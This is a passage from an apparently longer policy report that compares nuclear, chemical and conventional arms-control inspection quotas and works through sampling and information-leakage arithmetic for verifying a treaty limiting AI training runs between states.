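By April 1963 the two sides also disagreed about procedure. Moscow wanted to fix the quota before the details, while the West would not name a final number until most of the details were settled. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a way round this in a joint letter, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). They proposed a quota covering several years, an idea from the neutral countries that would let the parties use inspections more flexibly. The letter gives no figure, but a press report in Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, cited sources who believed it was 30 inspections over seven years, a little over four a year. A multi-year quota would have eased Foster's problem, because the verifier would have had to hold back a last inspection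 only once in seven years instead of every year. It would also have let the Americans make many visits in one year, which the Soviet side had more reason to fear.

Agreement on the number of inspections might not have been enough to get a treaty ratified in Washington. Ratification needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and Richards and Zavales conclude that support for a comprehensive test ban would probably have been too weak even if Moscow had met the American terms. They report that Kennedy wanted well over the two-thirds minimum. People who wanted to keep testing had no reason to help the negotiators find a compromise.

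On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer. Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation, reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev would not allow a single inspection. Assured that the Americans had no intention of spying, Khrushchev compared them to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat. Khrushchev answered that it would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

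The three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor from outside the others' territory, and left underground tests legal. The treaty has no inspections and no control organisation. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed it before the Senate, their first condition was an extensive programme of underground testing. Over the next three decades six countries exploded more than 1,500 nuclear devices underground, about one a week.

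The dispute was over a problem that was already disappearing. According to Richards and Zavales, by the early 1970s it was clear that about zero earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China were indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. Seismologists had reached the monitoring capability that Washington wanted in 1963 by the late 1960s. A limit of magnitude 4.75 looked equal but would have restricted the Soviet side far more, because that magnitude turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site. The proposed criteria for inspection could also have exempted a real test. Under a rule the Soviet side proposed, any event deeper than 60 kilometres would have counted as an earthquake and could not have been inspected. When the Americans exploded 3 kilotons at a depth of 350 metres in New Mexico in 1961, their seismic estimate put the depth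 at about 130 kilometres.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 replaced the quota with a vote. Any member may request an inspection of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, which goes ahead if at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council approve. This removes the argument over the number of inspections, but a state that suspects a powerful rival may not get enough votes. The treaty has not entered into force, so nobody has used this procedure for a real inspection.

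### The IAEA's ceiling on inspectors' time

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that renounced nuclear weapons agreed to let the IAEA check their civilian plants, while the nuclear-armed members had no such duty. Industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan worried about industrial espionage and the burden on their firms. The model agreement that the IAEA's members negotiated in 1970 and 1971, INFCIRC/153, therefore requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and to request only the minimum information it needs. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors must be willing to study the documents on the state's premises and leave them there.

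The agreement also caps the inspectors' time, which it measures in man-days. A man-day is one inspector's access to a plant for up to eight hours in a day, and 300 man-days make a man-year. The agreement measures material in effective kilograms. For plutonium, this is the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 100 kg at 20% enrichment counts as 4 effective kilograms.

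Let E be the plant's inventory or its annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. Where E is no more than 5, the agency may make one routine inspection a year. Above that, the yearly maximum is:

| Type of plant | Most routine inspection in a year |
|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 man-days |
| Other plant with plutonium, or with uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E man-days, but never less than 450 |
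| Any other plant | 100 + 0.4 × E man-days |

The pilot reprocessing plant from the earlier discussion of accounting errors separates about 800 kg of plutonium a year, so its cap is 30 × √800, or about 849 man-days. A plant that handles ten times as much plutonium has a cap of 30 × √8,000, or about 2,683 man-days, which is only 3.2 times as high. Any plant in this category with less than 225 kg has the minimum cap of 450 man-days.

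The square root gives large plants less inspection time per kilogram, which makes them harder to verify. Suppose the smaller plant's plutonium sits in 1,000 containers of 0.8 kg. A state that wants a significant quantity has to empty ten of them, so the 90% goal takes 206 checks, as in the invented log. If the larger plant has 10,000 such containers, the state still needs to empty only ten, and the 90% goal takes 2,057 checks. If inspectors at the smaller plant have just enough time for 206 checks, the square root gives those at the larger plant time for about 650, and the chance of detection falls to about 50%. Real inspectors also rely on seals, cameras and measurements of the total, so the loss is smaller in practice. The formula, which doesn't specify a detection probability, still gives the owners of large plants some advantage.

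Two other provisions resemble parts of a query budget. The agency may carry out some of its routine inspections without notice, chosen by random sampling. It may also ask for a special inspection, outside the cap, if it lacks the information to do its job. In 1993 it asked for one at two undeclared sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A reserve of extra checks therefore lets the verifier ask for more access and learn something from a refusal, but the verifier still needs governments that are willing to act on that refusal.

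### Missile quotas

American and Soviet negotiators first agreed on numbers of short-notice inspections in the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side could make 20 a year at the other's declared sites for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. These were in addition to inspections to check the initial declarations and watch the missiles' destruction. The annual quota fell because the risk was lower once the two sides had destroyed the missiles and inspectors were mainly checking that nobody had brought any back.

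Factories needed a separate arrangement. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and checked that no banned SS-20 missiles left through its gate. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah in the same way. A yearly quota of visits could not describe this arrangement, because the inspectors were there continuously. They watched the gate but did not inspect the production lines.

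Both sides used this experience when they moved on to long-range missiles. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one, and that the superpowers accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before the more sensitive long-range ones. The inspection protocol of START I, signed in 1991, is 74 pages long. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) calls the treaty's verification regime by far the most detailed up to then.

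New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each under the treaty's counting rules. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, compared with 28 under START I. American officials defended the cut by saying that Russia had about 35 sites to inspect, compared with about 70 in the Soviet Union, and that inspectors could now do in one visit what had previously taken two. Ten of the 18 were "Type One" inspections at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers. The other eight were "Type Two" inspections at places such as storage sites, which held only non-deployed weapons.

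A Type One inspection at a missile base followed the order that Cankaya proposes for computing records. The host first told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile was carrying. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the host opened it. Covers hid the shape of the warheads but not their number. If the host said an object on the missile was not a nuclear warhead, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector. An honest host revealed almost nothing at this stage beyond what it had already declared.

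Ten Type One visits a year checked very few missiles. Suppose that a side has 500 missiles, has put an extra warhead on 50 of them, and that each visit opens one missile at random. The chance of finding at least one violation is about 65% in the first year, and about 96% over three years if the cheating continues. The cheating would add 50 warheads to the 1,550 allowed, or 3%. This rate of inspection was enough because a violation of that size would not have changed the balance between the two countries, and because each side was also counting the other's launchers by satellite.

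Under New START, the two sides had made 328 inspections by February 2023, almost all of them before the pandemic stopped the visits in March 2020. That is about 36 a year, the most the treaty allowed them combined, so both sides treated the quota as a target. The visits never resumed. Russia refused them in August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, and suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process the following February, as Perkovich recounts in *No Losers*. The treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. The quota had not changed since 2011 and both sides had used it in full for nine years, but it still lapsed for reasons unrelated to its size.

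### Chemical plants and the challenge nobody has made

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has many more members and covers a whole civilian industry. Its inspectors choose sites from the large group of lower-risk plants by weighted random selection. The annex on verification limits each country's yearly inspections of these plants to three plus 5% of its declared plant sites in the group, with a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites can receive up to 8 inspections a year. The limit reaches 20 at 340 sites, so a country with 1,000 sites receives no more inspections than one with 340, and each of its plants is less likely to be inspected. As with the IAEA's formula, the largest industries receive the fewest inspections relative to their size.

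A host may protect secrets through managed access, which lets inspectors in without letting them see everything. The host can remove papers, cover equipment and shut down computers. It can ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of searching them all. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present, so the result is close to a choice from a fixed list of answers.

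Any member may also demand a challenge inspection at any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused member cannot refuse. It can limit the inspectors' access, but it then has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in some other way. The convention sets no quota for these demands, but the organisation's executive council can stop an inspection that it considers frivolous or abusive if a three-quarters majority votes to do so within 12 hours.

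No member is known to have used this right since 1997, although governments have openly accused each other of breaking the convention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that formal challenges go unused when a great power backs the violator. A state may also hold back because the inspection will clear the accused if it has had time to clean up, and because the accuser may have to reveal intelligence to say where the inspectors should look. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore suggest that under an AI treaty, anomalies in computing data should trigger such inspections automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation.

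### What set the numbers

Treaty texts give the number of inspections but seldom the reasons for it, so the third column of the next table is an interpretation of the circumstances.

| Agreement or proposal | Limit | What seems to have set it | What the inspected side got in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, American position | 20 a year, later 7 | Estimates of earthquakes, then the Senate | Equal rights abroad, exclusion of defence sites |
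| Test ban, Soviet position | 3 a year, later none | Secrecy about missiles and weakness | Nothing, since there was no deal |
| INFCIRC/153 | 30 × √E man-days at sensitive plants | Cost and commercial secrecy | Predictable ceilings, access to civilian nuclear trade |
| INF Treaty | 20, then 15, then 10 a year | Symmetry, and a falling risk | The same access to American bases |
| New START | 18 a year | Number of bases, symmetry, cost | The same access, covered warheads |
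| Chemical Weapons Convention | 3 plus 5% of lower-risk sites, at most 20 | Cost and fairness between large and small industries | A limit on visits, managed access |

The American request for 20 was the only one of these figures that statistics influenced directly, and it rested on an estimate that was badly wrong. The American share of 30% was at least an attempt to decide how much detection was enough. The missile quotas depended on an exchange that both sides could see was fair, since each received as many inspectors as it sent. An AI agreement between two states with similar numbers of data centres could use the same principle. If one side had three times as many large clusters, equal quotas would give it a third as many inspections per cluster as the other, making it easier for that side to hide a violation.

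Concessions did the most to bring agreement when they changed what an inspection involved. The Americans cut the number of inspections they demanded by nearly two thirds between 1960 and 1963, but the Soviets did not change their offer, because fewer visits by the same 14 foreign experts did little about espionage. In the INF and New START talks, negotiators found ways to inspect by watching a gate or counting covered objects, and then agreed on fairly large numbers of inspections. A government drafting a query budget would do well to settle what one check reveals before it negotiates how many to allow.

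### Comparing treaties by score

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification. START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START (56.84), the INF Treaty (53.74) and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran (48.82). The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82 and the Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons from the sea floor, 13.82. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than the rest.

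The score combines six things: how many verification mechanisms an agreement has, how deep the access goes, how independent the inspectors are, whether inspections start automatically, whether the agreement covers each side's own means of observation, such as satellites, and how many stages of a weapon's life it includes. The team chose the weights, giving the most to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and published a tool that lets readers change them. The score leaves out the number of inspections a year, so START I and New START are less than two points apart, although New START allowed ten fewer inspections a year.

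Some results also depend heavily on the choice of variables. The Antarctic Treaty scores only 17.35, yet it gives observers from its main parties complete freedom of access to all areas at any time, with no quota. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow could demand equally strict checks of each other. That explanation fits the missile treaties but not the agreement with Iran, which opened only Iran's programme to inspection in return for relief from sanctions.

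The analysis by Andersson Sundén and colleagues covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other in 95% of cases and institutions inspect in 4.9%, compared with 47.4% in multilateral treaties. The 4.9% represents at most four mechanisms, so the tenfold difference is based on very few cases, though its direction is plausible. Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other. All ten clauses that forbid interference with the other side's satellites and sensors are in bilateral treaties.

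These counts describe what negotiators wrote down and don't show how many inspections took place or whether they caught anyone. The chemical convention's challenge provision, for example, counts as a mechanism even though no member has used it. The article also warns that AI companies could hire away the inspectors at several times their pay, and that AI changes every 6 to 24 months while the chemical convention's procedures have largely held since 1997. It says bilateral and multilateral treaties differ because two states can organise mutual inspections themselves, but a large membership can't easily coordinate hundreds of them, and because governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated.

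## Dividing the budget among verifiers and sites

When an agreement has several verifiers, the inspected party's total leak is everything they learn together. Suppose five states each hold one session with Rowstron's inspector and ask 40 questions, each with four possible answers. Each state can learn at most 80 bits. If they ask different questions and pool the answers, they can learn up to 400 bits, enough to reconstruct a 256-bit key. If they all ask the same 40 questions and get the same answers, they learn at most 80 bits between them, leaving at least 176 bits of the key unknown.

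The inspected party can't tell whether its verifiers share their answers with each other. Allies often share intelligence, and a state outside the alliance may steal the answers from its least careful member. A prudent government has to plan for a combined leak of 400 bits, even if each verifier promises to keep its answers to itself.

The ticket in Rowstron's design limits one session. The inspected party also signs a token naming each verifier it admits, so it can count its answers to all of them. The verifiers can't see that count, so a state that wanted to avoid an awkward inspector could claim that others had already used up the budget. To prevent this, all the verifiers would need access to a shared register of signed tickets.

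If five states each examine their own random 67 records from the invented log, there is a 97% chance that at least one finds a sign of the violation, compared with 50% for one state alone. But one shared sample of 293 records would give the same 97% chance with one batch verdict instead of five.

### Inspections received and inspections made

Two European treaties dealt with several verifiers by separately limiting how many inspections a state must accept (its passive quota) and how many it may carry out (its active quota). The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, capped the tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The Treaty on Open Skies (2002) allowed members to fly unarmed aircraft with cameras and other sensors over each other's territory. The United States and Russia have left Open Skies,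 and Russia has left the CFE Treaty, but the rules are still useful models.

The CFE treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* set each state's passive quota as a percentage of its "objects of verification", such as brigades, airfields and storage sites. A state with 200 of them had to accept 40 inspections in the first 120 days and 20 in each of the next three years, while it destroyed surplus weapons. It then had to accept 40 in the following 120 days and 30 a year after that. The rate was highest when inspectors had new declarations to check. An AI agreement could likewise allow more checks in the months after each state first declares its data centres.

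Under the protocol, no state had to accept more than half of its yearly quota of these inspections from any one country, so a single rival could not take all 30. A state also could not inspect another member of its own group of states more than five times a year. Inspections within a group counted against the quota of the state that received them, so without this cap an ally could have used up the quota on lenient inspections and kept rivals out. An AI agreement with a shared limit on answers would need a similar rule, or a friendly government could use up the budget on harmless questions.

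An annex to the Open Skies treaty, *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*, fixed each state's passive quota, the number of flights it had to accept. The United States had to accept 42 flights a year, Russia and Belarus together 42, Germany 12 and Portugal 2. No state's total active quota, the number of flights it could conduct, could exceed its passive quota. The treaty also entitled each state to as many flights over another as the other had over it, but the first distribution did not apply this strictly. The United States received eight flights over Russia and Belarus, which received four over the United States.

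A passive quota limits what the inspected party reveals to everyone, because it counts every state's visits. An active quota mostly determines who chooses the targets. Under Open Skies, for example, any member could request copies of the data from another member's flight. The first distribution allowed eleven states or groups of states to make 28 flights over Russia and Belarus. Spain had none of these flights, but it could request the pictures from all 28. Limiting American flights therefore did little to limit what the United States could see.

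The treaty's drafters also closed a loophole that a query budget would have. If bad weather or a faulty sensor cut a flight short, the observing state could keep the data only if the flight counted against both states' quotas. Without this rule, a state could have collected pictures, cut the flight short and asked for another flight. The same rule would fit an AI inspection session that stops early, so that either the session counts in full or the verifier gives up the answers.

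States also pooled inspection findings under the CFE treaty, though no treaty rule required it. *Changes in Europe Influence CFE Treaty Implementation* describes how NATO opened VERITY, its database of inspection reports, to the eastern members in November 1993. The database had no legal status. Twelve of the fourteen accepted, so 28 of the 30 treaty members could read much of what the others had found. States that had been enemies four years earlier pooled their findings because it helped them prepare inspections. A government that opens its records to one member of an AI agreement should likewise expect the members to share what they learn.

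A treaty also has to specify whose quota an inspection uses when a state keeps its equipment abroad. Under the CFE protocol, an inspection of forces stationed abroad counted against the quota of the state that owned them. An American company's data centre in another country raises the same question. If inspections there counted against the host, they could use up a small host's quota, while the company's home state would have fewer inspections of its own.

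### One inspectorate or several

States can avoid duplicate answers by having a joint inspectorate ask the questions for all of them. The record of arms control treaties doesn't settle whether they should. *Who Watches* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examines 99 verification mechanisms, apparently the same ones that Andersson Sundén and colleagues counted. Institutions handled only 21% of them, but they handled 9 of the 13 that deal with challenge inspections, a small sample. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with two-party arrangements between governments and AI laboratories while building the basis for an international inspectorate.

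A joint inspectorate protects secrets better than separate national teams because it can release one set of answers for everyone. But it holds all the information in one place, so a spy inside it could learn more than a spy inside one national team. A cheater that fooled its AI system would also fool every member, whereas five national systems might have different blind spots.

States can get some of both benefits by running several inspectors inside one enclosure and releasing only their combined verdict. Suppose five inspectors, one from each state, read the same 67 records. Each recognises a bad record 80% of the time and wrongly flags one innocent record in 1,000. If the enclosure counts a record as bad only when at least two inspectors flag it, the group recognises 99% of bad records and wrongly flags about one innocent record in 100,000. The chance of a false alarm on the whole sample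 drops from 6.5% with one inspector to less than 0.1%. No single state can raise or suppress an alarm, and the verdict still reveals only one bit.

These figures assume that the five inspectors don't share blind spots. The arrangement also requires an enclosure that every government trusts. Harack and colleagues propose a jointly verified data centre that can run privacy-preserving computations, and it could host a common inspection like this one. Building it would be a larger project than agreeing on a quota, and states would probably argue about where to put it.

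A government that won't rely entirely on shared answers could keep a few questions for itself. Of 40 questions in a session, the five states could choose 30 jointly and share the answers, and each could ask two more in private. Each state would then receive 32 answers. Together they could still hold at most 80 bits, because the agreement counts all 40 questions.

States have found it easier to share inspection visits than secrets. NATO invited eastern inspectors to join its teams in January 1993, and 83 NATO-led multinational teams had inspected sites in eastern Europe by June 1994. Germany opened more than half of its inspections to guests. The head of its verification centre recalled that the inspected countries found it hard at first to understand why the guests had come. NATO (1994) counted almost 200 inspections by joint teams in 18 months. These countries were moving closer together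 at the time, so this is weak evidence about how rivals would behave. Cankaya suggests mixed teams for rivals too, because inspectors of diverse backgrounds would watch each other, which makes it harder for the verifier to use one of them as a spy.

### The least-checked site

Once each verifier has its share of the checks, it has to decide how to divide them among sites. Suppose a state has two data centres, with 100 and 400 records in their logs, and a forbidden run would touch 10 records at either one. For a 50% chance of detection, the verifier needs to examine 7 records at the smaller site and 27 at the larger one. If it divided the same 34 checks equally, it would have an 86% chance of catching a run at the smaller site but only a 36% chance at the larger one. The cheater would put the run at the larger site, so an equal split guarantees only a 36% chance of detection.

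If verifiers examine the same share of records at each site, here about 6.7%, a cheater has no reason to prefer one site and little to gain from dividing the run between sites. Each bad record has the same chance of escaping wherever it is, so ten bad records split evenly between two sites escape about as often as ten in one log.

This is why a state can't be allowed to exempt its most secret site. If a verifier checks 67 of 1,000 records at each of three sites and none at the fourth, the average chance of detection across the sites is 38%, but the chance of catching a cheater who uses the fourth is zero. Halving the sample at the secret site is only slightly better, because it cuts the chance of detection there from 50% to 29%. The CFE protocol let an inspected state declare a structure or location a "sensitive point" and delay, limit or refuse access to it. Such an exception may be tolerable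 for a few rooms on a base, but not for an entire data centre.

A state can protect its secret site by agreeing to less revealing answers about it instead. The inspector would read the same share of records there as at other sites, but the enclosure would combine the secret site's verdict with that of an ordinary site. If the combined verdict was a failure, the verifier would learn only that something was wrong at one or both sites. Or the enclosure could release a single verdict on the secret site at the end of the year, covering all four quarters, which cuts four bits to one but delays any warning. Either way, the chance of detection stays the same.

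A data centre in disputed territory could also go uninspected, even if no one meant to exempt it. BITS (2018) reports that Open Skies flights no longer covered Crimea after Russia annexed it in 2014. Russia offered to include Crimea in flights over its own territory, but the other members refused because they did not recognise it as Russian.

### Several strata at once

Planners can divide a sample by type of item as well as by site. The method in the IAEA's manual draws a separate sample from each stratum of similar items, which protects against a cheater that takes a little from every stratum. But planners can lose that protection by rounding.

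Suppose a data centre's log lists 100 large jobs, each with 80% of the computing of a forbidden run, and 1,000 small jobs, each with 10%. A cheater that uses only small jobs needs ten, so checking 67 small jobs at random gives a 50% chance of detection. A cheater that uses only large jobs needs two, so checking 30 large jobs at random gives about the same chance. But if the cheater uses one large job and two small ones, the chance of detection falls to 39%, even with both sets of checks.

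The mistake was rounding 1.25 large jobs up to two. If the planner uses 1.25 in the sampling formula, the sample of large jobs rises from 30 to 43, and the mixed plan is again caught half the time. The manual's formula keeps the fraction for the same reason.

Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, show how much an inspector can overestimate the chance of detection by judging each stratum alone. Their example is an enrichment plant with 700 cylinders of depleted uranium, 500 of enriched uranium and 600 of natural uranium. If the cheater diverts material from a single stratum, the detection probability is lowest for natural uranium, at 13.2%. The worst combination of strata lowers it to 11.2%. The cheater takes 59.8 kg of uranium-235 from one enriched cylinder that holds 60 kg and the rest from the depleted stock, leaving the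 natural uranium untouched. Inspectors measure 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, so they have only an 8.8% chance of measuring the one that was tampered with.

In a second example, with four strata of plutonium, the detection probability is at least 90.8% for each stratum alone but 84.6% for the worst combination found. The plant is hypothetical, but the team chose its figures to be realistic.

To find the worst combination, the inspector first calculates, for each stratum, the lowest detection probability for every amount the cheater might take from it. The cheater can empty a few items or take a little from many, so this already requires a search. The overall detection probability is then

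1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃) …,

where P₁, P₂ and so on are the probabilities for the amounts taken from each stratum. The inspector looks for the division of the full amount that makes this as low as possible.

The search is difficult because the probabilities jump whenever the cheater needs one more item. Standard optimisation programs may stop at a division that is worse for the inspector than similar divisions but not the worst overall. Bevill and colleagues therefore divided each stratum's amount into 100 steps and tried every combination. With three strata, they tried 810,000 combinations in 15 seconds, but each additional stratum multiplies the work by up to 100. A faster method merges two strata at a time and drops every combination that another one beats. It gave the same answers in less than 0.3 seconds.

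Neither method removes the error that comes from using steps. Coarse steps skip over some of the cheater's best plans, so the calculated detection probability is always too high. In the plutonium example, the calculated probability fell from 90.8% to 84.6% as the steps became finer. Bevill and colleagues say it is unclear how fine the steps should be in practice. Two governments checking the same plan with different steps could get different results, so an agreement would have to specify the calculation as well as the target.

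Once inspectors can calculate the worst case quickly, they can shift a fixed number of checks between strata until the worst case is as good as possible. Bevill and colleagues mention this as a future use. It would suit an AI agreement, where the verifier has a fixed capacity to read records and the mix of jobs changes every quarter.

### Rivals of unequal strength

Equal treatment is easy to define when two states have similar data centres. Suppose instead that one state leads in AI and the other lags. The leader logs 4,000 records a quarter and the laggard logs 1,000. The leader's jobs are also five times as large, so a forbidden run would fill only two of its records but ten of the laggard's. The next table compares four ways of setting the number of checks on each state, starting from 67 on the laggard. All the figures are illustrative.

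| Rule | Checks on the leader | Chance of catching the leader | Chance of catching the laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 67 | 3% | 50% |
| Scaled to the number of records | 268 | 13% | 50% |
| Scaled to the amount of computing | 1,340 | 56% | 50% |
| Equal detection probability | 1,172 | 50% | 50% |

Equal numbers of checks are the easiest to negotiate and explain to a legislature, but they leave the leader almost free to cheat. Scaling checks by the number of records also fails, because it ignores the size of the jobs. Scaling by computing makes the chances of detection nearly equal, since the higher sampling rate roughly makes up for the smaller number of bad records. But each state has to disclose its total computing, which it may regard as secret.

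Open Skies mixed these principles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the treaty's quotas as based loosely on territory. Canada had the same 12 flights as Britain, a much smaller country, and the United States had as many as Russia and Belarus together. Parity between the two largest powers seems to have mattered more than geography. The CFE treaty came nearer to equal detection. With 15% of objects inspected each year, a violation in one brigade had about a 15% chance of discovery whether the state had 40 objects or 400. But a percentage quota gives a state a reason to declare too little, since leaving out half its sites halves its inspections. The CFE protocol partly countered this by allowing challenge inspections of undeclared areas of up to 65 square kilometres.

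For AI, equal detection is the best of the four rules, because each state needs the same assurance that the other isn't carrying out a forbidden training run. The two states may still need different detection levels for deterrence. If the laggard would gain twice as much from cheating as it would lose by being caught, checks have to catch it at least 67% of the time, while 50% is enough for a leader whose gain equals its loss. Openly setting a higher level for one side would be insulting and make the treaty hard to ratify, so it is simpler to apply 67% to both. For the leader, this means 105 checks instead of 67 on a log of 1,000 records, but with batch verdicts the extra 38 checks don't add any answers.

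The harder complaint is that equal budgets may do unequal harm. A bit about the leader's training schedule may show the laggard which methods are worth copying, while the leader may already know most of what the laggard's log contains. If a bit leaked by the leader does three times as much harm as one leaked by the laggard, equal budgets of 42 bits harm the leader as much as 126 bits would harm the laggard. But the laggard may also have secrets to protect, such as its own weakness, which Britain wanted to hide between the wars.

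The leader could ask to give fewer answers. Reducing the checks on it would be the wrong remedy, because that would make cheating easier for the state with the most computing. One batch verdict a quarter for all its sites, one follow-up of ten verdicts a year and no tolerated faults would limit its leakage to 14 bits a year, a third of 42. The drawback is that the verifier could trace only one alarm a year, and an accidental hardware failure would start an investigation. The laggard might accept this if it got something else in return, such as earlier notice of declared runs.

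### A complete budget

This example combines the preceding steps for two states with four data centres each. Each site has 1,000 records a quarter, and a forbidden run would touch 10 of them. Each quarter, after the inspected state has committed to its records, a joint random draw selects 67 records at each site. An inspector in the enclosure reads them and releases one verdict per site. The figures are illustrative and apply to each state for one year.

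| Item | How it is calculated | Most that it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Routine verdicts | 4 sites × 4 quarters | 16 bits |
| Two follow-ups | 2 × 8 verdicts | 16 bits |
| Up to three faults | Pattern of missing verdicts among 32 | 9.6 bits |
| Total | | About 42 bits |

A follow-up takes eight verdicts because halving 67 records down to one takes seven, and the verifier then asks about the last record alone. If the agreement also allows five questions about the inspected party's explanation of each alarm, the total released rises to about 53 bits. A separate verdict on every record would release 1,072 bits even without any faults.

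The budget also allows the inspector to read 67 × 16 = 1,072 records a year in each state. Visitors to the sites check that the devices on the cables are the ones both sides approved, and no formula limits how much they learn while there. One visit to each site a year, on a random date, might be enough if cameras and guards watch the equipment the rest of the time, which Cankaya's design requires anyway.

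If a run leaves 10 bad records at one site in one quarter, the verifier has a 50% chance of catching it. If the state does the same in all four quarters, the chance rises to 94%. Cheating for a single quarter is therefore unprofitable only if the state would lose at least as much by being caught as it would gain by going undetected. Cheating is much riskier for a state whose programme needs a full year of hidden computing.

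False alarms need the most care. If the inspector wrongly flags one innocent record in 1,000, each verdict has a 6.5% chance of being a false alarm, so there would be about one false alarm a year. In 8% of years there would be more than two, which would exhaust the reserve. If the enclosure re-examines flagged records before releasing anything, the chance of any false alarm in a year falls to about 0.1%, provided the mistakes are random.

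### Changing the assumptions

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the rest of the budget.

| Change | Caught if it cheats in one quarter | Caught if it cheats in all four | Most the answers can reveal in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 94% | 42 bits |
| The run touches 5 records | 29% | 75% | 42 bits |
| The run fits in one record | 7% | 24% | 42 bits |
| Each site has 2,000 records | 29% | 74% | 42 bits |
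| The inspector misses one bad record in five, at random | 42% | 89% | 42 bits |
| A disguise has a 20% chance of fooling the inspector every time | 40% | 75% | 42 bits |
| The run is at a site missing from the list | 0% | 0% | 42 bits |
| One verdict covers all four sites | 50% | 94% | 32 bits |
| Three verifiers have separate budgets and pool them | 88% | Over 99% | 125 bits |
| The inspector gives a verdict on every record | 50% | 94% | 1,072 bits |

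The number of answers released per sample affects secrecy most, followed by the number of verifiers with their own budgets. Faults and follow-ups matter much less. A budget with neither would still reveal up to 16 bits.

If a cheater can hide smaller runs than expected, the verifier can compensate by reading more records. If a run touches only five records, reading 130 at each site restores the 50% detection level, and the leakage rises only from 42 to 44 bits because the follow-ups are slightly longer. If a run fits in one record, the verifier has to read 500 records at each site, or 8,000 a year in each state. That takes a lot of computing, but the answers can still reveal only about 46 bits. If the parties notice that they have overestimated the size of a run, they can therefore correct for it mostly with extra inspection capacity.

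Sampling records at declared sites can't detect cheating at an undeclared one. If a violation has a 1 in 5 chance of being at an undeclared data centre, the chance of catching one quarter's cheating falls to 40%, and even reading every record at the declared sites raises it only to 80%. If a visit, a satellite picture or a power bill revealed the hidden site half the time, either figure would rise by 10 percentage points. The two governments should therefore agree on the list of sites, and on the right to look for others, before debating whether 67 is the right number.
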